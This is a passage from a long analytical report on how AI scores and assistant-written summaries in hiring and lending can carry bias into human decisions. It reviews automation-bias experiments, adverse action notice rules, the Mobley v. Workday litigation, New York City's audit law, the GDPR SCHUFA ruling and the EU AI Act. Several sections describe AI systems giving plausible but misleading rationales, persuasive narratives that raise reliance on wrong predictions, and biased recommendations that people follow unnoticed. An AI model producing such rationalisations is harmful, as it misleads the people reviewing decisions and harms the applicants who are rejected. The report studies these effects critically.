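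The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this principle to AI in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm, and that they could not pick the closest phrase on a sample form if it was not the real reason. The duty comes from the act and the regulation, so it would still apply if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

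Copying the largest SHAP contributions into a notice may not satisfy the duty either. In Pratama and Tseng's upstream model, a record of past default contributed almost nothing directly, because the model relied on the loan's grade, an internal rating that already reflected past defaults. Such a notice might cite the grade and omit the defaults. Pratama and Tseng warn that it could describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision. The notice might also be too vague, since a grade is one of the lender's own standards.

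Credit memos raise a harder problem. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan because a memo wrongly cites a limited credit history. A notice giving that reason would accurately describe the officer's decision, even though the memo misrepresented the score. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Regulation B was written for reasons that lenders compose themselves. They consider it unsettled whether a generated reason must be traceable to the application, and who is responsible for it when another company's model produces it.

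### What remains of disparate impact in credit law

The duty to give reasons matters more now that federal regulators have stopped using disparate impact in most lending cases. Regulation B had provided for disparate impact claims since 1977 under the name "effects test", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A CFPB rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the test. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists two other changes, to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but neither removes the right to reasons.

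The CFPB argues that the act itself, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never allowed claims based on unequal effects. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* quotes Brad Lipton, a former senior official at the bureau, who called the rule an invitation to discriminate and thought the courts might reject it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued on October 29 to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

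Enforcement changed before the rule took effect. In the spring, the bureau told Congress that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

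The legal blog post *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) explains that mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's new rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business credit. State laws also still apply, although lenders are challenging at least one. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association asked a federal court in September to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race.

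The right to reasons is a poor substitute for disparate impact claims. If an upstream model for car loans lowered applicants' scores for years out of work, a woman who was refused would learn the reason from an accurate notice, but not that it had excluded far more women than men. Even if she could prove the difference, a federal regulator would be unlikely to act without evidence that the lender had intended it.

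## What human readers do with biased recommendations and reasons

A slanted summary or a false reason harms an applicant only if the person who reads it acts on it. Recruiters and loan officers could notice that a score looks wrong and overrule it, which is the usual argument for keeping a person in the process. They could also defer to a machine's suggestion even when it conflicts with their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Most experiments show people a recommendation without reasons, and a few add written reasons. No published experiment appears to have compared whom recruiters choose when they see a score biased against a group with and without an assistant's summary of it.

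### Choices that copy a biased recommendation

The largest experiment on hiring tested recommendations without accompanying text. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 résumé-screening tasks completed by 528 people in the United States. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The four qualified candidates were all men, and other people had rated their work histories about equally highly. Their names and membership of student and heritage groups signalled their race.

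The researchers invented the AI's recommendations so that they could control its bias. To find a realistic level of bias, they had three language models rank résumés and measured how often white candidates came near the top. The moderately biased AI favoured either white candidates or the other group at that rate. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

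Participants who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured the white candidates and how often participants gave them two of the three places.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
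| Equal | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Recommended only the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants chose the groups at similar rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were about as skewed as its recommendations. Their choices differed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then they chose the favoured group 85% to 90% of the time. The results for moderate bias are less certain, because three of the eight comparisons with no advice or unbiased advice were not statistically significant.

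The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so these percentages must first be converted. If white candidates get two of the three places 75% of the time, each white candidate has an 87.5% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 62.5% chance. The impact ratio is 0.71, which fails the rule. At 90.4%, the ratio is 0.58. It could not have fallen below 0.50, because even a participant who always chose both white candidates had to interview one of the others, whereas a recruiter with only two places to fill could exclude the other group entirely.

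Participants who thought poorly of the advice were little protected from its influence. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without advice.

The participants came from a paid research site, and their most common answer about hiring experience was "a small amount". In an exploratory analysis, more experienced participants did not seem to resist the bias better. Nobody's job depended on the choices. The AI gave simple recommendations, and Wilson and colleagues note that people might respond differently to scores.

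### Biased advice with a merit-based reason

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested what happens when biased advice comes with a respectable reason. The 294 participants played hiring managers, and each made 60 choices between two candidates. They saw a photograph of each candidate and marks from 2 to 10 for experience, references, soft skills and education. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with an AI's recommendations, and the last 20 alone again. In each phase, 14 of the 20 pairs consisted of a man and a woman. For those pairs, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to the others.

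About half of the participants saw only the recommendation. The rest also saw a "what if" explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if that person's education had been better. The researchers' program wrote these explanations by finding a mark on which the rejected candidate had done worse. But the recommendation was based on gender, so a better mark would not have changed it. The explanation rationalised the recommendation with a true detail, like the late software project in the employment example.

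Across the groups, participants followed the advice between 63% and 75% of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.123). When the candidates were comparable, participants agreed with the AI in about 70% of choices. Someone who ignored the advice would agree with it about half the time by chance. The rate would be 70% if the advice determined 40% of the choices and the other 60% split evenly.

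Only eight of the 294 participants mentioned a systematic bias when an optional question at the end asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool. About 65% made some substantive comment, so skipped answers explain only part of the low number. Another 51 participants tried to work out the AI's rules, guessing, for example, that it gave more weight to education or preferred the candidate on the left.

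Kuhl and Bush's result is good evidence that people can follow biased advice without recognising it. But they do not report how many of the eight had seen explanations, so it remains unclear whether explanations hide bias better than a bare recommendation does. Comparing the two would test this directly.

The reasons did seem to affect later choices. In the last 20 choices, participants who had seen recommendations without explanations shifted towards the gender that the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted towards the other gender. These shifts differed significantly (p = 0.003).

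Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance. Participants may have partly recognised the AI's bias and overcorrected for it. They may also have felt that they had passed over enough people of one gender and tried to balance their choices, which they could have done without distrusting the AI.

The result could also be due to chance. To separate bias from differences in merit, the researchers counted only pairs with equal total marks, which left 130 participants, with 31 to 37 in each group. The significant result is also a difference between the groups, and it does not establish that any one group moved reliably from its own starting point.

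Even if the reversal is real, it came too late to help the candidates the AI had disfavoured. Participants had already rejected them about as often with explanations as without.

### Narratives and the decision to reject

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, found that written reasons can increase compliance with a recommendation, although the recommendation itself had a much larger effect. The study had 228 people screen 48 real health proposals for MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The screeners, 72 experts connected with the programme and 156 students and recent graduates, had two and a half minutes for each proposal.

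GPT-4 judged the proposals on five criteria and recommended rejecting 28 of them. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale for each criterion. The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's, including decisions they made without its recommendation.

| What the screener saw | All proposals | Proposals GPT-4 passed | Proposals GPT-4 rejected |
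|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 54% | 78% | 38% |
| Recommendation alone | 73% | 88% | 60% |
| Recommendation and narrative | 75% | 88% | 65% |

For the proposals that GPT-4 rejected, the recommendation alone raised screeners' agreement with GPT-4 by about 22 percentage points, and adding a narrative raised it by about five more. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a narrative. The narrative made no significant difference for rejections on factual grounds, such as the lack of a prototype.

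A screener can look for a prototype in the application, but a confident paragraph about quality is harder to check. Judgements of a candidate's "fit" are also hard to check, and Nghiem and colleagues found that the wording of these judgements can vary with the applicant's name.

More agreement with GPT-4 would be welcome if GPT-4 had been right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study, reports on 3,002 decisions. Screeners who got AI recommendations, with or without narratives, did better than those who got none, but adding narratives brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the newest version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with narratives did not.

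The narratives also led screeners to reject substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that the panel had four members, and that screeners let through fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. Neither account gives error rates, so the size of the trade-off is unclear. An employer with hundreds of applicants might accept the trade-off, because wrongly rejecting one good candidate does little harm to the employer, though it does more to the candidate.

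The agreement rates give a rough idea of how advice could carry a disparity into decisions. In an earlier example, an upstream model wrongly rejected 20 of 100 qualified women and 10 of 100 qualified men. Suppose recruiters treated men's and women's files alike and agreed with rejections as often as the screeners did. Without advice, they would reject 38% of these 30 wrongly rejected people, or about eight women and four men. They would reject 12 women and six men with a bare recommendation, and 13 women and six or seven men with a narrative.

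In this calculation, most of the added disparity comes from the recommendation and a small part from the prose. It borrows rates that combine GPT-4's correct and incorrect rejections, and people may catch the incorrect ones more often. It also uses the average effect of narratives, which would understate their influence on subjective judgements.

### Reliance on predictions that are wrong

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict whether someone in census data had a high income or whether a student had passed a course. The outcomes were known, so the researchers could check whether each decision was correct. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral,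 persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

Participants who read narratives followed the predictions more often, but their decisions were no more accurate. Only the neutral style differed significantly from the bare prediction (p = 0.03). Extremely persuasive narratives had less effect on reliance and slowed people down, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. Ordinary professional prose may therefore be enough to make an assistant's output more influential.

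Greater reliance can leave accuracy unchanged if people also follow more of the wrong predictions. Suppose an AI is right with probability a, and a narrative raises reliance by c percentage points when the AI is right and w points when it is wrong. In a choice between two answers, accuracy changes by

ac − (1 − a)w.

If an AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow three percentage points more of its correct predictions and seven points more of its wrong ones are as accurate as before. Marusich and colleagues' exploratory results fit this pattern, because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones.

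An employer that monitored only overall accuracy could miss a change in which applicants are harmed by mistakes. If the wrong predictions mainly underrated women, and the correct ones were spread evenly, the added reliance would lead to fewer interviews for women even though the error rate stayed the same. Marusich and colleagues did not compare groups in this way.

Weaker evidence from another experiment points in the same direction. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which participants caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave fluent explanations and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox" but dropped the phrase in August 2026, when their revised analysis found that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were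 not quite significant (p = 0.055).

A reader who is unsure about an applicant can also postpone the decision, for instance by asking the applicant about a career gap. AI advice may make people less willing to do that. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong.

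In a study where the AI's advice was always wrong, access to it almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether participants asked for the advice or it simply appeared. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them more cautious, but still far less cautious than people without AI. Accuracy would fall much less in everyday use, where the advice is not always wrong. The loss of caution is more relevant to recruiters, who have no correct answers to check against and may treat a fluent summary as enough information to decide.

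### When people resist biased advice

People do not always adopt an AI's bias. Wilson and colleagues describe the results of several earlier studies, including Peng and colleagues (2022) and Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce it. In one of these studies, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) tested recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates and found that people relied on the advice less when they noticed its bias.

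Noticing a bias therefore seems to affect how much it sways people, and some biases are easier to notice than others. Among Wilson and colleagues' participants who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by only about 4 percentage points on average when a severely biased AI followed familiar stereotypes about race and status, but by about 49 points when it was equally biased in the opposite direction. They may have recognised and discounted the stereotypes but not the unfamiliar pattern.

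This kind of resistance offers little protection against laundering. A recruiter might become suspicious of an AI that recommends only white men for management jobs, but a summary that lists career gaps as a concern for some women and some men is much harder to recognise as biased. Almost everyone missed the pattern even when Kuhl and Bush's AI chose the same gender in all 14 mixed pairs.

The form of the advice can matter too. Adam and colleagues (2022) studied decisions about whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health emergency. Biased advice did less harm as a flag describing the case than as an instruction. By that logic, a recruiter should feel freer to make their own judgment after reading "two years out of work" than after reading "limited match". But a description can still steer a reader if it mentions only facts that support the score, as some of the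 summaries in the payroll example did.

Reading an application closely may help people question an AI's recommendation. In an experiment by Lane and colleagues, when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given a narrative explaining the rejection. A careful reader can check a specific reason against the application. But checking may not have caused the disagreement, because screeners who already doubted the recommendation may have looked for evidence against it.

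Marusich and colleagues' participants also showed some judgement, since they followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. About 30% of those who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who saw neutral narratives and 22% to 24% among those who saw persuasive ones, but these differences were not significant.

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people whose judgements conflicted with advice presented as coming from AI. The advice was linked to lower confidence, and the decline was larger among people who rejected it. A recruiter who correctly overrules a biased score might therefore feel less sure of the decision than a colleague who wrongly accepts it.

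### Whether expertise protects professionals

Most of these participants were not recruiters or loan officers, but the available evidence gives little reason to think that such professionals would be better at spotting a bad recommendation. In the MIT Solve experiment, the advice and narratives affected experts and non-experts in much the same way. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which family doctors and lay people judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help. The study suggests that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good, even though some participants were doctors.

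*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, provides the most detailed evidence on experts. They recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the analysis of whether one thing causes another. Each worked with an AI coding agent to analyse data about a policy and recommend expanding or ending it. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

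On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But its preferences on the earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. A person can therefore make the last decision fairly independently and still reach the conclusion that earlier advice made likely.

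Participants' accounts left out much of this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although they remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Something similar could happen when a hiring manager records why an applicant was rejected. If a score penalised two years out of work and the assistant called the gap a concern, the manager might write "worried about gaps in employment" and sincerely believe it was their own judgement. Someone reading the file later would see the manager's reason but no sign of the score, which matters wherever the law relies on human review.

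The experiment does not show that participants judged badly, because both options were defensible each time and the agent may have made good arguments. It also did not concern protected groups, and its participants worked with the agent throughout the analysis. A recruiter who spends a minute on a summary has less chance to be persuaded, but also less chance to form an independent view.

Questioning the assistant might not help either. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they tried to check its output, GPT-4 responded with more persuasion. A recruiter who asks an assistant to defend "limited match" might get a better argument for the score but no new evidence about what produced it.

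### Reading a summary of a score

The experiments are most informative about assistants that restate a score's result in words, because those summaries act like recommendations. Showing a recruiter both the score and the summary adds a further risk. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports an MIT finding that people can mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion.

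In the employment example, women's scores averaged 5 points less than men's. Suppose a recruiter reads the files and rates the two groups equally. If the recruiter gives that rating and the score equal weight, the gap in the combined rating is 2.5 points. Now suppose the assistant's summary only restates the score, but the recruiter counts it as a third opinion and gives all three equal weight. The score's share of the judgement rises from a half to two-thirds, and the gap grows to 3.3 points even though the summary added no information.

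The score can also influence how the recruiter reads the file. People are subject to anchoring, as language models are, so someone who sees "55" first may judge the same career more harshly than someone who sees "85". Both anchoring and a deliberate decision to trust the AI would make people agree with it more often, and the experiments described here do not separate the two.

The results of these experiments are harder to apply to summaries that only describe an applicant. Adam and colleagues' results suggest that such summaries may influence recruiters less than outright recommendations. But participants in the hiring experiments also saw the résumés or marks and could have checked the advice against them, while a recruiter who reads only a summary would have to open the file to do that. This could make summaries more influential. The MIT Solve experiment does not settle which effect is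 larger. It measured the effects of recommendations and narratives but not of the summary itself, because screeners in all three conditions could open an AI-written summary of the proposal.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o explained their own judgements in the experiments on narratives, but an assistant in a hiring system may be explaining a score from another company's model. Readers probably cannot tell from the explanation whether the assistant produced the score itself. They might trust a score more because it comes from a specialised hiring tool, or less because they have seen that tool make mistakes.

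Professional recruiters also have stronger reasons to be careful than people on a paid research site, because they will have to work with the people they hire and may face complaints from those they reject. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that such incentives would reduce uncritical reliance but not eliminate it. Time pressure has the opposite effect, and recruiters often have less than the four minutes that Wilson and colleagues allowed for five résumés.

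Experience helps people most when they find out whether they were right. Marusich and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every decision, but narratives still increased reliance on wrong predictions. Recruiters seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. If a score underrates women, those rejected because of it cannot prove it wrong at that company, so the recruiter may go on trusting it.

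## Whether human review takes the score outside the law

When a recruiter reads "Limited match" and rejects an applicant, the employer can truthfully record that a person made the decision. That is a weak defence to a disparate impact claim, which concerns the effects of a selection practice whether or not a person makes the final decision. It is a much better defence under newer laws on audits, notices and explanations, because many of them apply only if software plays a large enough part in the decision.

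The company that supplies the upstream model never rejects anyone in its own name. *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on AI hiring tools, will help settle whether it is still liable for the model's scores.

### The supplier as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. According to the complaint, he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley did not sue the employers. Federal discrimination laws mainly bind employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Mobley argues that Workday became its customers' agent when they delegated screening applicants to its software.

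Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this theory in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage a judge must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the order contains no finding that the software discriminated. Lin held that a supplier is not an agent if its software merely applies the employer's criteria. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. But Workday's tools allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others, which is a traditional hiring function whether a person or a program performs it.

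Lin also thought Workday's position would leave a gap in the law. Suppose a supplier secretly builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges. An employer that knows nothing about it has not discriminated intentionally, and without agency liability the supplier would not be liable either.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because screening applicants is different from finding them. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The surviving federal claims therefore depend on disparate impact, which federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing but private plaintiffs can still use.

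Workday then argued that it does not recommend applicants. Lin rejected this in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She reasoned that software can participate in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature rates an applicant's fit for a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. The plaintiffs could try to prove an unequal effect for the whole group regardless of how much weight each employer gave the ratings.

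Under that order, applicants belong to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. These conditions fit many generated summaries. A rating of "low" is already a word, so an assistant that rewrote it as "limited match" would probably still communicate the result. A summary that listed only unflattering facts would be a harder case, because the applicant would have to show that the choice of facts conveyed the rating.

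The spreadsheet comparison also affects who is responsible for the assistant. If an employer tells it to flag every career break longer than a year, the assistant is applying the employer's criterion, and its supplier resembles the spreadsheet's maker. If the employer asks only for "concerns" and the language model treats career breaks as a concern, the supplier is closer to Workday's alleged position.

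### The June 2026 ruling

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to the state because Workday designs and runs its tools at its California headquarters. The claims can therefore cover applicants who live elsewhere. Lin also relied on *Raines*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, to hold that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove first that a Workday customer broke the law.

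The ruling also let a claim about proxies for disability proceed. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring algorithms can screen people out because of medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, gives gaps in employment history as an example. Workday replied that its technology assesses only job qualifications, not protected traits. Even if true, that would not answer the claim, because a model can treat continuous employment as a qualification and so penalise people for having been ill.

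### Where the case stands

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, and on November 10 Workday opposed the request. It also asked her to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's filings. Workday argues that because its customers choose which features to turn on and their recruiters decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether it acted as an agent. It adds that most people in the age group have no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert had no data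 on age and gave no opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But a list of rejections from both kinds of employer cannot show whether their rejection rates differed, because most applications fail with or without AI. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports testimony that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the rates differed, which will be difficult without applicants' ages.

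The people suing Workday will also have to do without its bias tests. In May a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday can therefore tell the public that rigorous testing confirms its tools do no harm while withholding the results from the plaintiffs.

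Even if the plaintiffs win, the agency theory adds the vendor as a defendant but does not release the employer. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) warned that employers are responsible for their vendors' mistakes, even when a vendor advertises its tool as free of bias.

A newer lawsuit does not depend on who made the decision. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold creates profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). They rely on consumer-reporting law, which gives people rights over certain reports about them even when a human makes the final choice. If the suit succeeds, applicants might be able to see and dispute the text a recruiter read.

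### New York City's coverage test

Local Law 144, the New York City law that requires annual bias audits, covers a hiring tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly. The tool must produce a "simplified output", such as a score, category, ranking or recommendation. The employer must then use that output in one of three ways:

- as the only factor in the decision;
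- as one of several criteria, with more weight than any other;
- to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The answers in the table are for the payroll applicant with a score of 55. They are interpretations of the rules' wording, because the rules do not mention generated summaries.

| What the recruiter receives | Is there a simplified output? | Would the law apply? |
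|---|---|---|
| "Score: 55", with facts from the file | Yes, a score | Only if the score is used in one of the three ways |
| "Limited match", with facts from the file | Probably, because the phrase puts the applicant in a category | Only if the category is used in one of the three ways |
| Facts chosen to suit the score, with no rating | Not in the text, though the score behind it is one | Doubtful, because the recruiter never weighs the score itself |
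| No summary, because the employer summarises only applicants who score 60 or more | Yes, a score | Yes, because the score alone excluded the applicant |

The law most clearly applies when an employer uses a score cutoff to decide which candidates get a summary. No recruiter reads about the candidates below the cutoff, so the employer relies solely on the score for them, however carefully a person reviews the rest. It is hardest to tell whether the law covers a summary that contains only facts. The rules exclude tools that merely translate or transcribe text, and choosing facts to match a score goes well beyond that, but a list of true statements does not look much like a score or a category.

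An assistant can even take a heavily used score outside the test. Suppose a recruiter gives equal weight to the score, the assistant's summary and their own reading of the résumé. The employer could argue that the law does not apply because no criterion counts for more than the others. But if the summary only restates the score, the score counts for two-thirds of the judgement, as in the earlier example of a repeated opinion. The city could reply that the score and its summary are one criterion, a reading that seems closer to the law's purpose.

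Employers make this assessment themselves, which may partly explain why *Null Compliance* found so few published audits. Mills reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit and criticised misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, with fines of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one, so 30 days of use could cost up to $44,000. But the city would first have to establish how much weight recruiters gave the score.

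### When producing a score is already a decision

European data-protection law has a similar threshold. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a version of the argument that a lender or employer can always avoid this rule by having a human sign the decision.

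A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency to delete some data and provide information about the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's decision counted, because the lender would be responsible without knowing how the agency calculated the score, and the agency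 would have no duty to explain it. Lin gave a similar reason for treating a software supplier as an agent, although the two rulings rest on unrelated laws.

The GDPR permits such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. People must also have safeguards, normally including the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. They are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in 2025, the Court held that this information must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A plausible rationalisation by an assistant would not meet that standard.

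#### If the score arrives only as prose

Suppose a credit agency sends its scores to a bank, where an AI assistant converts them into memos for an analyst who never sees the scores. The memos describe all 50 applicants with low scores as having "limited capacity to repay", and the analyst refuses 48 of them. The bank has received the score, and its refusals follow the score almost exactly, so there is a good argument that the bank draws strongly on it.

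The refusal rate alone does not show whether analysts relied on the score. If they would have refused 46 of those applicants after seeing the same files without a score or memo, they may mostly be agreeing with the score instead of relying on it. If they would have refused only 25, the bank would find it much harder to describe the memo as background information. The judgment does not specify a percentage or explain how to separate reliance from agreement.

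A supplier that ran both models might send the bank only the memo and argue that no probability reached a third party. That argument fits the literal wording of the ruling, which concerned a "probability value". But the Court interpreted "decision" broadly so that people would not lose protection when the work is split between companies. Exempting a supplier because it sent a memo instead of a probability would recreate that loss of protection.

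The ruling fits less well when a bank or employer scores applicants itself, because there is no third party. The question is then whether the final decision was solely automated. Under guidelines from European data-protection authorities, human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. A recruiter who opens the résumé and sometimes disagrees would probably meet this standard, but one who approves a hundred summaries an hour might not. Although the case concerned credit, Article 22 also applies to hiring.

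### Hiring and credit under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts less weight on who makes the final decision. It classifies systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. An upstream model in hiring or consumer lending clearly falls within these categories, even if a person always decides.

The assistant's legal position is less certain. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which means automatically using their personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or financial situation. An assistant that writes "limited match" is evaluating the applicant, which probably counts as profiling. One that condenses a résumé without judging it is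 more likely to qualify for the exemption, but less so if a score influences which facts it includes.

The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow effective human oversight. Employers and lenders must assign that oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and must retain any logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers are specifically required to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. An employer can also take on a supplier's duties by changing a system's purpose, for instance by setting up a general chatbot to evaluate applicants.

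None of these duties yet applies to hiring and credit tools. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028. Until the duties apply, the GDPR and national discrimination laws provide most of the protection.

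### State rules on tools that only assist

Several American states now regulate tools that leave the decision to a person. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that "facilitates human decision making" about employment. That phrase includes an assistant that writes summaries from scores. Employers must keep data used in or produced by these systems for four years, which should preserve both the score and the summary.

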